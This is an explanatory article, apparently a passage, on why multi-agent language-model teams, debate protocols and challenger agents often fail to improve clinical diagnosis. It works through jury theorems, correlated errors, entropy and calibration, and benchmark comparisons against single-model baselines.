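# Why multi-agent collaboration and challenger agents can fail to improve clinical reasoning in language models

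## How several language models are set to work on one diagnosis

A multi-agent diagnostic system uses several language models, or several copies of one model, to reach a single diagnosis for one patient. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is how the models behind today's chatbots answer medical questions. Developers build teams of models because they expect a team to make fewer mistakes than one model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of LLM-based Agents in Medicine* that pooling the findings of agents for radiology, pathology and laboratory analysis "reduces diagnostic uncertainty". In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some teams did better than a single model, others did no better, and some replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

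### Agents and the model underneath

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a place in an exchange of messages. The role comes from the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model along with the case. If the prompt opens with "You are a cardiologist", the reply is treated as a cardiologist's opinion. The software can add a radiologist by sending the same case to the same model with a prompt that opens with "You are a radiologist". An agent "reads" a colleague's answer when the software copies that answer into the agent's prompt.

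In many teams, every agent runs on the same model. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) describes a simulated clinic with five agents, including a patient, a doctor and a specialist, "all sharing the same LLM (GPT 4.1)". The doctor agent can consult the specialist agent for up to five rounds.

Researchers disagree about how much a role prompt achieves. Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *MedAgents*, argue that role-play brings out medical expertise that the model learned in training but that ordinary prompts do not elicit. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a failure in which agents with specialist titles instead produce the same generic medical knowledge, reducing the consultation to "redundant viewpoints". On either view, a prompt cannot supply facts that the model never learned, so the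 team needs an outside source for them, such as a search tool or a different model.

### One case under four arrangements

In an invented case, a 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department two weeks after a knee operation. She is short of breath and has sharp chest pain when she breathes in, a pulse of 110 and a temperature of 37.9 °C. Her chest X-ray shows a small shadow at the base of the right lung. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The main alternative is pneumonia, which also causes fever, chest pain and a shadow on the X-ray.

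The simplest arrangement is a **majority vote**. The software sends the same case to the model five times. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If three answers name embolism and two name pneumonia, the vote returns embolism. Each agent answers without access to the others' answers, so neither good nor bad arguments can spread.

In a **panel**, each agent writes an opinion from a specialist role and a chair merges the opinions. The radiologist agent focuses on the shadow and favours pneumonia. The surgeon and the internist favour embolism because they give more weight to the recent operation and the fast pulse. The chair may follow the majority or side with the radiologist. In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Almasoud (2026) built such a panel from a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist, with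 a chairman who saw the case and all three opinions. The same model, GPT-5.1, was prompted to play every role.

Two early medical designs extended the panel. In Tang and colleagues' 2023 system, the experts vote on a draft report, and the model revises it until all of them approve or the attempts run out. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds a moderator that first grades each case's difficulty. An easy case goes to a single clinician agent, a harder one to a multidisciplinary team, and the most complex to a series of teams that pass reports along.

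In **debate**, the agents revise their answers after reading one another's. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out an early and influential protocol and tested it on arithmetic, chess and factual questions. Several copies of a model first answer alone. The software then shows each copy the other answers and asks for an updated response, and this step repeats. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. For the woman with chest pain, suppose two agents start from embolism and one from pneumonia. All three may end up agreeing on embolism because the third reads about the knee operation in the others' answers and switches. They may instead agree on pneumonia because the third agent's answer is the most fluent and gives a confident account of the shadow.

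The fourth arrangement has a **proposer, a challenger and a judge**, with the challenger assigned to disagree. The proposer diagnoses embolism. The challenger objects that fever and a shadow on the X-ray fit pneumonia. The proposer replies that a clot in the lung can cause both, and the judge reads the exchange and gives the final diagnosis. In Almasoud's version, the challenger must look for contradictory evidence "regardless of the initial diagnosis's strength", so it has to object even to a sound diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a prominent current system, also includes a challenger.

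### What the designs borrow from medicine

Panels imitate the multidisciplinary meeting, in which doctors from several specialties discuss one case together. Dahl, Bergheim and colleagues (2026), in *Direct clinician–pathologist multidisciplinary review and diagnostic revision in children with gastrointestinal disorders*, followed weekly meetings of this kind at a German hospital. The diagnosis changed in 12 of 59 discussions, 8 times mainly because the meeting combined clinical, laboratory, imaging and tissue findings. The study had no comparison group, and a changed diagnosis is not necessarily more accurate. Still, the people at these meetings brought different kinds of evidence, whereas the agents in Almasoud's panel all receive the same text.

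The other pattern for these systems is the second opinion, which is valuable because the second doctor is independent. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines a second opinion as a re-evaluation by "a second, independent doctor from the same medical field" and cites earlier studies in which about 10% of internal medicine patients received a new diagnosis. In the studies that *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* reviews, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57% of cases and changed it in 13 to 15%. Two prompts to one language model fit this definition poorly, because whatever the model failed to learn is missing from both opinions.

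The idea of a challenger comes instead from research on doctors' errors. One such error is anchoring, the tendency to fix on one piece of information, often the first, and adjust too little to what comes later. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for it in 108,019 emergency visits by US veterans who had heart failure and were short of breath. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits when the triage note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not. Yet embolism was about equally common in the two groups within 30 days (1.2% and 1.1%). Ly and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how patients described their symptoms may explain part of the gap in testing.

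Another clinician's first impression can also act as an anchor, according to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. Debate among agents could cause the same anchoring, because every round after the first begins with other agents' impressions.

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis early and giving little further thought to the alternatives. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, measured it in 58 medical students by placing a striking but misleading detail in written cases. Mean accuracy was 0.27 without the detail and 0.11 when the detail came at the start, where students also spent less time per word. The researchers had told the students to work fast, which may have enlarged the effect. They attribute the problem partly to lack of knowledge, because in their earlier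 work bias had no effect on doctors who knew which findings separate look-alike diseases. If language models resemble doctors in this respect, a challenger with no more knowledge than the proposer may help little.

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, designed a team of agents to counter anchoring and premature closure. One agent, prompted to be quick to assume, made the first diagnosis. A devil's advocate worked against anchoring, and in the best version a senior doctor agent steered the group away from premature closure. They ran the team five times on each of 16 cases in which bias had misled real doctors. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs, but after discussion the correct one was among the team's top two in 61. That is a large gain, but because no first diagnosis was correct, the study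 could not test whether the devil's advocate would lead the team to abandon a correct one.

### Diagnostic uncertainty in numbers

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a case, ideally with a probability for each. Suppose the proposer puts embolism at 0.7, pneumonia at 0.2 and viral pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining around the lungs, at 0.1. Diagnostic uncertainty is how widely belief is spread over such a list. Its usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits:

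H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when the diagnosis is certain. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* works through an example with four equally likely diagnoses, where entropy is 2.0 bits. For the proposer's list, the three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.16 bits. When the challenger points out the fever and the shadow, the probabilities move to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and entropy rises to about 1.56 bits.

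Whether the objection helped depends on whether the 0.7 was accurate. Suppose the system produced the first list for 100 patients. If 70 of them had an embolism, 20 had pneumonia and 10 had pleurisy, the list's probabilities were accurate. If the numbers were 40, 35 and 25, the list was overconfident about embolism. Its Brier score would be higher, and therefore worse, in the second case. For each patient, the score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the facts (1 for the disease the patient has, 0 for the others).

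| Stated probabilities | Entropy | Mean Brier score if 70, 20 and 10 patients have the three diseases | Mean Brier score if 40, 35 and 25 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.16 bits | 0.460 | 0.790 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.56 bits | 0.595 | 0.655 |

The same rise in entropy makes the forecasts worse if the original confidence was justified and better if it was too high. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the leading diagnosis is right, stays at 70% in one scenario and 40% in the other because embolism leads both lists. An evaluation therefore also needs to measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a system that gave every patient the overall frequency of each disease would be well calibrated but of little use.

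Current models tend to be overconfident. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on three sets of medical questions and found that the probability it gave its chosen answer exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points on average. In 180 of its 237 errors, the model had given the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.9. Some added doubt would therefore make its probabilities more accurate on average, even if the doubt came from objections with no medical content. A good challenger also has to lower confidence more in wrong diagnoses than in right ones.

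A fall in entropy is also an unreliable sign of progress. *MedClarify* (2026), which presents an agent that asks patients follow-up questions, tracks entropy from turn to turn and treats a faster fall as more effective updating. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which a patient has a cough and the correct diagnosis is viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. Asking about pain cuts normalized entropy (entropy on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.718 to 0.624 but leaves a wrong diagnosis in the lead. Asking about sweating instead raises it slightly, to 0.723, with the correct diagnosis in the lead. For this reason, *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) uses separate scores for how far belief has concentrated and how much probability the true diagnosis has gained.

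### Unfounded doubt and false consensus

Unfounded doubt is a loss of confidence in a correct diagnosis because of an objection that adds no real evidence. In the invented case, the challenger pointed to the fever and the shadow, which were known from the start. A clot can cause either, and the proposer had already accounted for both. If the judge still lowers its confidence in embolism from 0.7 to 0.4, another equally weak objection could make pneumonia the leading diagnosis. Almasoud describes "artificial doubt" when a challenger must object to everything.

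False consensus is agreement among agents that does not reflect checked evidence or a correct answer. It lowers entropy. Suppose all three debaters give pneumonia a probability of 0.95 because the first answer was well written. A doctor would see a unanimous team, though a single gap in one model may have produced all three votes. Du and colleagues noticed early that their agents were "relatively 'agreeable'", perhaps because of training on human feedback. They also found that prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

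Developers can add a challenger to prevent easy agreement, or ask the agents to converge to prevent baseless objections, but each remedy makes the other failure more likely. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, says the value of a team depends on whether its communication "produces additional evidence rather than repeated model outputs". For the woman with chest pain, the additional evidence would be a CT scan of the arteries in her lungs, but none of the four arrangements, as described above, includes ordering one.

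## What theory predicts when models discuss a case

Of the four arrangements, the majority vote has the oldest theory. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the jury theorem, which concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. Suppose that every member is right with the same probability, that this probability is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Then a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. (The theorem compares groups of odd size, which cannot tie.)

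### Pooling separate opinions

Suppose five agents choose between embolism and pneumonia and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and nine agents would raise it to 73%. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, five votes would lower accuracy to 32%.

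These gains depend on the agents' errors being independent, meaning that one agent's error gives no information about whether the others erred. Five copies of one model are unlikely to meet that condition. In the extreme case, all five are right about the same 60 of 100 patients and wrong about the other 40, so the vote is right about 60 patients, the same number as a single agent.

Partial overlap can be worse than that. Suppose half of all cases are straightforward, and each agent gets 90% of them right. The other half contain a misleading finding, and each agent gets 30% of them right. Each agent's overall accuracy is still 60%. A majority vote of five agents raises accuracy from 90% to 99% on the straightforward cases but lowers it from 30% to 16% on the misleading ones. Overall, the vote is right 58% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent. A larger panel would bring that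 figure closer to 50%.

The agents in this example never communicate, but their errors coincide because they all receive the same misleading finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to treat votes as independent whenever the voters do not influence one another, because shared evidence and shared concepts also produce correlated errors. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, all the votes usually depend on one body of evidence. The same is true when agents all receive the same case description.

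Pooling can still help despite some of this dependence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that, under more defensible premises than Condorcet's, large groups are "fallible but better than small groups". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such premise, which is that voters must be 70% accurate at least as often as they are 30% accurate, and the same must hold for every other pair of accuracies equally far above and below 50%. The invented cases violate this premise because voters are 30% accurate on half of them but not 70% accurate on the other half.

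Doctors who form their opinions separately come closer to Condorcet's conditions. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve cases alone. Each person submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers merged the lists by formula, without discussion, giving 1 point to a first-ranked diagnosis, 1/2 to a second and 1/3 to a third. A list counted as correct if its top three included a correct diagnosis.

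Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases and groups of nine in 85.6%. Even pairs did 12.5 percentage points better than individuals. Groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points under stricter scoring, which counted one diagnosis per person and only the group's first choice. On cases in a specialist's own field, pairs of non-specialists were correct 77.7% of the time and lone specialists 66.3%. Nearly 80% of the participants were trainees, and teaching cases may differ from ordinary practice, so the size of the gain in a clinic is uncertain.

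Pooling works well for open-ended diagnosis partly because incorrect answers are spread over many diseases while correct ones accumulate on a single disease. Language models' errors are less spread out. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 cases from the same platform to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. The models agreed with each other on the top diagnosis more often than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38% of cases. The five models came from different companies, so copies of a single model probably share even more of their errors.

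### Debate among agents that count answers

Pooling works because the models answer separately. Debate removes that separation, so it needs to provide some other benefit. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which debate provides no benefit on average.

In their model, each agent holds a positive number for every possible answer. Suppose an agent holds 3 for embolism and 2 for pneumonia. Its belief in embolism is 3/5, or 0.6, which is also the probability that it will name embolism when asked. The agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the agent's numbers, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents the language model's uncertainty about the case, and the second represents the randomness in how it generates text.

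After each round, the agent counts the answers it has read, including its own, and adds the counts to its numbers. Suppose three agents all start at 3 and 2, and each reads all three answers. One round can end in four ways:

| Agents that name embolism | Probability | New numbers | New belief in embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6 and 2 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5 and 3 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4 and 4 | 0.500 |
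| 0 | 0.064 | 3 and 5 | 0.375 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives an average of 0.6, exactly where the agents began.

The same holds for any starting numbers. Let S be the sum of an agent's numbers, p its belief in the correct answer and n the number of answers it reads. Its number for the correct answer is then pS. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected number of correct answers among the n is np. The expected new belief is therefore

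(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but the movements cancel on average.

A vote taken after the debate can be slightly less accurate than one taken before it. In the example, a majority of the three agents is right with probability 0.648 before the round. After the round, all three hold the same belief, which may have moved in the wrong direction, and the probability falls to 0.642.

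Choi and colleagues also give a theorem about voting among more than two options. With enough agents, a vote will probably find the correct answer even if each agent names it less than half the time, as long as they name it more often than any other answer. The guarantee is weak for small teams. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, the theorem guarantees only that the vote is right 9.5% of the time, while the exact figure is 68%. The case for voting in small teams therefore rests more on experiments than on this theorem.

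The martingale result requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents arranged in a line, each reading only its neighbours, may not. Suppose three agents in a line each start with a belief of 0.5 and only the first answers correctly. Their beliefs become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, which average 0.38, so the middle agent, which reads both others, no longer matches the average. A ring of four agents or a team whose members start with different beliefs can also break the condition. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a mixed team is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and each agent's numbers add up to the same total.

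A more consequential assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the model, a sound argument for embolism and a poor one for pneumonia have equal weight. Supporters of debate hope that correct arguments persuade more often than incorrect ones, but the updating rule excludes that possibility. The proof therefore covers only agents that count answers, and experiments are needed to show how closely language models resemble them.

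Choi and colleagues tested teams of five agents on seven question sets, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Averaged over the seven sets, voting scored 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama, while the best form of debate scored 73.8% and 69.9%. The results were closer on a set of 272 professional medicine questions. With Llama, voting scored 82.0% and the best debate 80.2%. With Qwen, voting scored 79.4% and the debates scored between 80.5% and 81.6%, a lead of three to six questions. When the Qwen agents had different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist, the best debate led by five questions.

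If belief is a martingale, the average accuracy of individual agents should stay level from round to round. It stayed at about 80% for five rounds on the medical questions with Qwen, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A nine-point decline fits poorly with a martingale, although Choi and colleagues describe the curves as essentially flat. The decline suggests that agents abandoned correct answers on the logic questions more often than they adopted them.

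In another test, the software locked an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Accuracy on the medical questions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. No real system could do this, because it requires having the correct answers in advance. Still, the result means that at least one agent found the correct answer on many questions that ordinary debate got wrong.

Whether debate appears to help can also depend on how answers are extracted. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' 2023 study on school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and the vote scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues made every agent state its final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from software that misread correct answers.

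### One model with the same budget

A debate also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison should give the single model the same amount. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues that the single model should then do at least as well. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) lists Tran and Kiela's paper among the studies that support Choi and colleagues' conclusion.

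The argument uses a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct diagnosis, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which reading the case or the messages reduces entropy about the diagnosis. Since the messages derive from the case, they cannot contain more information about the diagnosis than the case does. An ideal single agent's lowest possible error rate is also no higher than the team's, because the agent could write the team's messages itself and then decide as the team would.

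A radiologist agent summarizing the case of the woman with chest pain might describe the shadow at the base of her lung but leave out her knee operation. A judge that reads only this summary cannot find out about the operation.

The inequality concerns the best possible use of information, and real language models fall short of that. It also matters less when the final agent reads the original case, as the chairman in Almasoud's panel did, because that agent loses no information. The specialists' opinions could still have helped the chairman notice a finding it had overlooked.

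Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on two sets of general-knowledge questions that require several facts in sequence. None was specifically medical. They used four models and gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the units of text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. In their version of debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the parallel-roles team, two solvers worked alongside a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the sequential team, agents worked through a plan one step at a time. The table gives average accuracy across the models and question sets.

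| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Parallel roles | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 38.7% |

The teams did better at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent led from 500 tokens upwards, but by 10,000 its lead over debate and parallel roles was less than one percentage point. With generous budgets, then, the evidence suggests equal accuracy more than a clear advantage for the single agent, although the single agent used far fewer of the tokens available to it. Tran and Kiela note that their token counts for Google's Gemini models are approximate.

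Their theory also predicts that teams can catch up when a single agent has trouble using its context. To test this, they corrupted the text given to one model. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking 70% of the text also favoured the team. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent kept its lead throughout. A cluttered patient record is probably more like text with irrelevant sentences than text with random words, so these results give only limited support for using a team for long records.

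Tran and Kiela also compared the errors of a single agent and a sequential team on 1,175 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were right on 265 questions, the single agent alone on 124, and the team alone on 72. Both were wrong on the remaining 714, and the correct answer appeared in either system's reasoning on only about 3% of those. So on most of the questions the single agent got wrong, the correct answer never appeared in the team's reasoning.

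### When a challenger raises accuracy

A challenger faces the same trade-off between rescuing wrong answers and losing right ones. The following formula is an illustration and does not come from a study. Suppose the proposer is right with probability p. The challenge overturns a right diagnosis with probability b and a wrong one with probability a. When it overturns a wrong diagnosis, the replacement is right with probability c. The new accuracy is

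p(1 − b) + (1 − p)ac

The first term covers right diagnoses that survive and the second covers wrong diagnoses that the challenge corrects. The challenger therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − p)ac > pb

The table applies the formula to 100 patients.

| p | a | c | b | Right diagnoses lost | Wrong diagnoses corrected | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15 | 6 | 0.41 |
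| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 | 3 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the challenge overturns 30 of the proposer's 50 wrong diagnoses, but only 6 of the replacements are correct. It also overturns 15 correct diagnoses, so accuracy falls from 50% to 41%. In the second row, the challenge again overturns 30 wrong diagnoses, but more of the replacements are correct and fewer correct diagnoses are lost, so accuracy rises to 60%.

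Medical knowledge affects all three of the challenger's probabilities. The challenger can raise a without also raising b only if its knowledge covers which findings count against a diagnosis. A high c requires knowledge of the disease that the proposer missed. A low b depends mostly on the knowledge of the proposer and the judge. For the woman with chest pain, that knowledge has to include the fact that a clot can explain the fever and the shadow.

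Suppose the system cannot distinguish good objections from bad ones, so a challenge is equally likely to overturn a right or a wrong diagnosis. Then a equals b, and the condition becomes c > p/(1 − p). Since c cannot exceed 1, such a challenger cannot help a proposer that is right at least half the time. A critic that must object to every diagnosis, as in Almasoud's rare-disease experiment, may come close to this case unless the judge can filter its objections.

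The third row shows why a stronger proposer has less to gain. The challenger is the same as in the second row, but the proposer now starts at 90% accuracy. Only 10 wrong diagnoses are available to correct, while 90 right ones are at risk, and accuracy falls to 84%. This challenger breaks even when the proposer is right 75% of the time. In general the break-even point is

p = ac / (ac + b)

The probabilities would probably change as models improved. A strong proposer's remaining errors tend to be on hard cases, where the right replacement is harder to find, which lowers c. A stronger judge might also dismiss weak objections more reliably, which would lower b.

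Tran and Kiela's error counts suggest realistic values if we treat the single agent's answer as the proposal and the team's answer as the revision. The single agent was right on 389 questions, and the team got 124 of those wrong, so b is 0.32. The single agent was wrong on 786, and the team got 72 of those right, so the product ac is 0.09. Accuracy falls from 33% to 29%. The team never saw the single agent's answers, so these numbers measure disagreement rather than persuasion.

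Agents under social pressure may give up correct answers even more often. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) found that when only one of three agents had the correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59 to 72% of cases. But that agent was outnumbered, whereas a proposer may face only one challenger.

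### When discussion adds something

The strict results above assume that agents only count answers or that they all work from the same information. Defenders of discussion can dispute both assumptions.

Discussion may help even when agents share the same model and case. A question such as "what else causes breathlessness after surgery?" could lead the model to recall a disease that its first answer left out. This would raise c in the formula without adding new facts. Tran and Kiela's error analysis gives some support for this. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the single agent. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the pattern was reversed, and the team's broader search often drifted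 from the question.

A second agent may not be necessary for this kind of recall. Tran and Kiela also prompted a single agent to list ambiguities in the question and compare interpretations before answering. On the harder question set, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 33.1% to 35.4% at 1,000 tokens, compared with 32.8% for debate. The same prompt did not consistently improve the open models' scores.

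*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) concludes from experiments that collaboration "redistributes what its models can already do" and cannot supply what they lack. The agents in each team ran on copies of one model. If a search tool or a different model supplies new facts, the data processing inequality no longer guarantees that a single agent does at least as well as the team.

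The theoretical case for discussion is strongest when the agents hold different evidence. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models deliberation as an exchange of evidence in which members share some of what they know and absorb some of what others share. Each piece of evidence has a positive or negative value depending on which option it supports, and each member adds up the values and votes accordingly. Members therefore respond to reasons, unlike the agents in Choi and colleagues' model.

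Suppose three agents each hold one fact about the woman with chest pain, scored so that positive values favour embolism over pneumonia. The first knows about the knee operation (+3), the second about the shadow (−1) and the third about the fever (−1). If they vote without discussion, pneumonia wins two to one, because the vote gives strong and weak evidence equal weight. If they share everything first, each arrives at a total of +1 and all three vote for embolism. Dietrich and Spiekermann find that deliberation reliably reduces this problem. Deliberation also helps when facts are informative only in combination, as a recent operation and a fast pulse might be.

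In their model, discussion can also do harm, for example when some evidence is much easier to share than the rest. Suppose the operation and the fast pulse are each worth +1, the shadow is worth −1.5, and each agent again knows one of these facts. The total is +0.5, and the first vote correctly favours embolism by two to one. If only the shadow comes up in the discussion, the first two agents each move from +1 to −0.5, and that single fact makes the team unanimous for pneumonia. To avoid this, Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that members share substantial evidence and that no kind of evidence has an advantage. But agents that all read the same case description have little evidence to exchange.

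## Experiments comparing teams with a single model on written cases

In many studies, every agent reads the same complete case or exam question, and the researchers compare the team's score with a single model's. In theory, discussion between agents should help least when they all have the same information. The result depends heavily on whether the single model replies at once, reasons step by step first, or answers several times and takes a majority vote. A team uses more computation than one quick reply, so a majority vote is a fairer baseline, and a single model given as much computation as the team is fairer still.

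### How the choice of baseline changes the winner

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four team designs with several ways of using one model. The four were MedAgents and MDAgents, both early medical systems; ColaCare, which imitates a multidisciplinary meeting; and ReConcile, which puts different models into one discussion. Every method in the table except ReConcile ran on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA asks about the abstracts of research articles. The researchers drew 200 questions for each column.

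| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA, multiple choice | PubMedQA, free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 77.5% | 80.6% | 91.2% |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 87.3% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Vote over several reasoned answers | 89.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| MedAgents | 85.3% | 83.9% | 81.6% |
| ColaCare | 84.7% | 83.5% | 81.7% |
| MDAgents | 78.8% | 77.2% | 62.5% |
| ReConcile | 78.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% |

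On MedQA, MedAgents scored almost 8 percentage points higher than a single model answering directly. But the same model did better than every team when it reasoned step by step, and a vote over several such answers did better still. The vote's lead over MedAgents was about nine questions, so it is only suggestive. On the multiple-choice PubMedQA questions, the best team led the vote by half a percentage point, or one question.

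A language model graded the free-form answers, and direct replies scored highest. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score by nearly 8 points, although it raised accuracy on both multiple-choice sets. Perhaps the grader gave brief replies higher scores.

Teams did better on questions about medical images. On 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology images, MedAgents scored 77.1% and the vote 69.6%, but a smaller model trained on medical images and text scored 89.1%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the records of 200 patients to predict the risk of death in hospital. They measured how often a method assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. DeepSeek-V3 alone did so 76.9% of the time and ColaCare 82.9%, but GPT-4o alone reached 86.0% and a network trained on hospital records 94.3%. In both tasks, discussion improved on the underlying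 model's performance, but models trained on relevant medical data performed better still.

An early comparison already showed that the choice of baseline matters. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, on the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set. With the best settings for each method, a single answer and an ordinary vote both scored 60%, and the debate protocol of Du and colleagues scored 64%. The highest score, 65%, came from a form of Medprompt, in which one model is given worked examples and answers several times with the options in different orders, and the most common answer is chosen.

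Debate was also poor value on PubMedQA. Over 500 questions, a single answer to each, with worked examples, scored 75% and cost about $2. ChatEval, a debate design, also scored 75% at its best but cost about $6. Medprompt scored 77% for $7.50.

Smit and colleagues suspected that debate was unusually sensitive to its settings. Multi-Persona, in which a "devil" agent contradicts an "angel" agent and a judge decides, was the weakest design on MedQA. Averaged over all the question sets, its final answers were less accurate than the angel's first ones. The researchers then instructed the agents to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. On 376 licensing-exam questions, raising that percentage improved Multi-Persona's performance by about 15% and that of Du and colleagues' protocol by about 5%, while ChatEval's hardly changed. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from worst to best on the full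 MedQA set.

This is weaker evidence for debate than the change in ranking suggests. The researchers tuned the setting on 376 MedQA questions that were also part of the later test. A devil that agrees 90% of the time also offers little challenge. The best setting varied with the kind of question, and strong disagreement helped on arithmetic puzzles written to mislead intuition, as the break-even rule for challengers would predict. The 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, so developers would have to tune it again for each model and kind of question.

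### What extra steps and tools add

A newer kind of agent system plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, the open-source OpenManus. They compared OpenManus running on Meta's Llama-4 with Llama-4 alone, answering without worked examples or tools.

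The researchers used three groups of tests. MedAgentsBench has 862 multiple-choice questions that fewer than half of a panel of language models had answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions, and the researchers used those on biology and medicine. Only AgentClinic requires the model to question a simulated patient and request test results. The table gives Llama-4's score on each test, followed by the score of the best version of OpenManus on that test.

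| Test | Cases | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentsBench | 862 | 23.2%, 30.3% | 276, 29,150 | 0.08, 20.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 222 | 5.0%, 8.6% | 1,061, 14,837 | 7.0, 11.3 |
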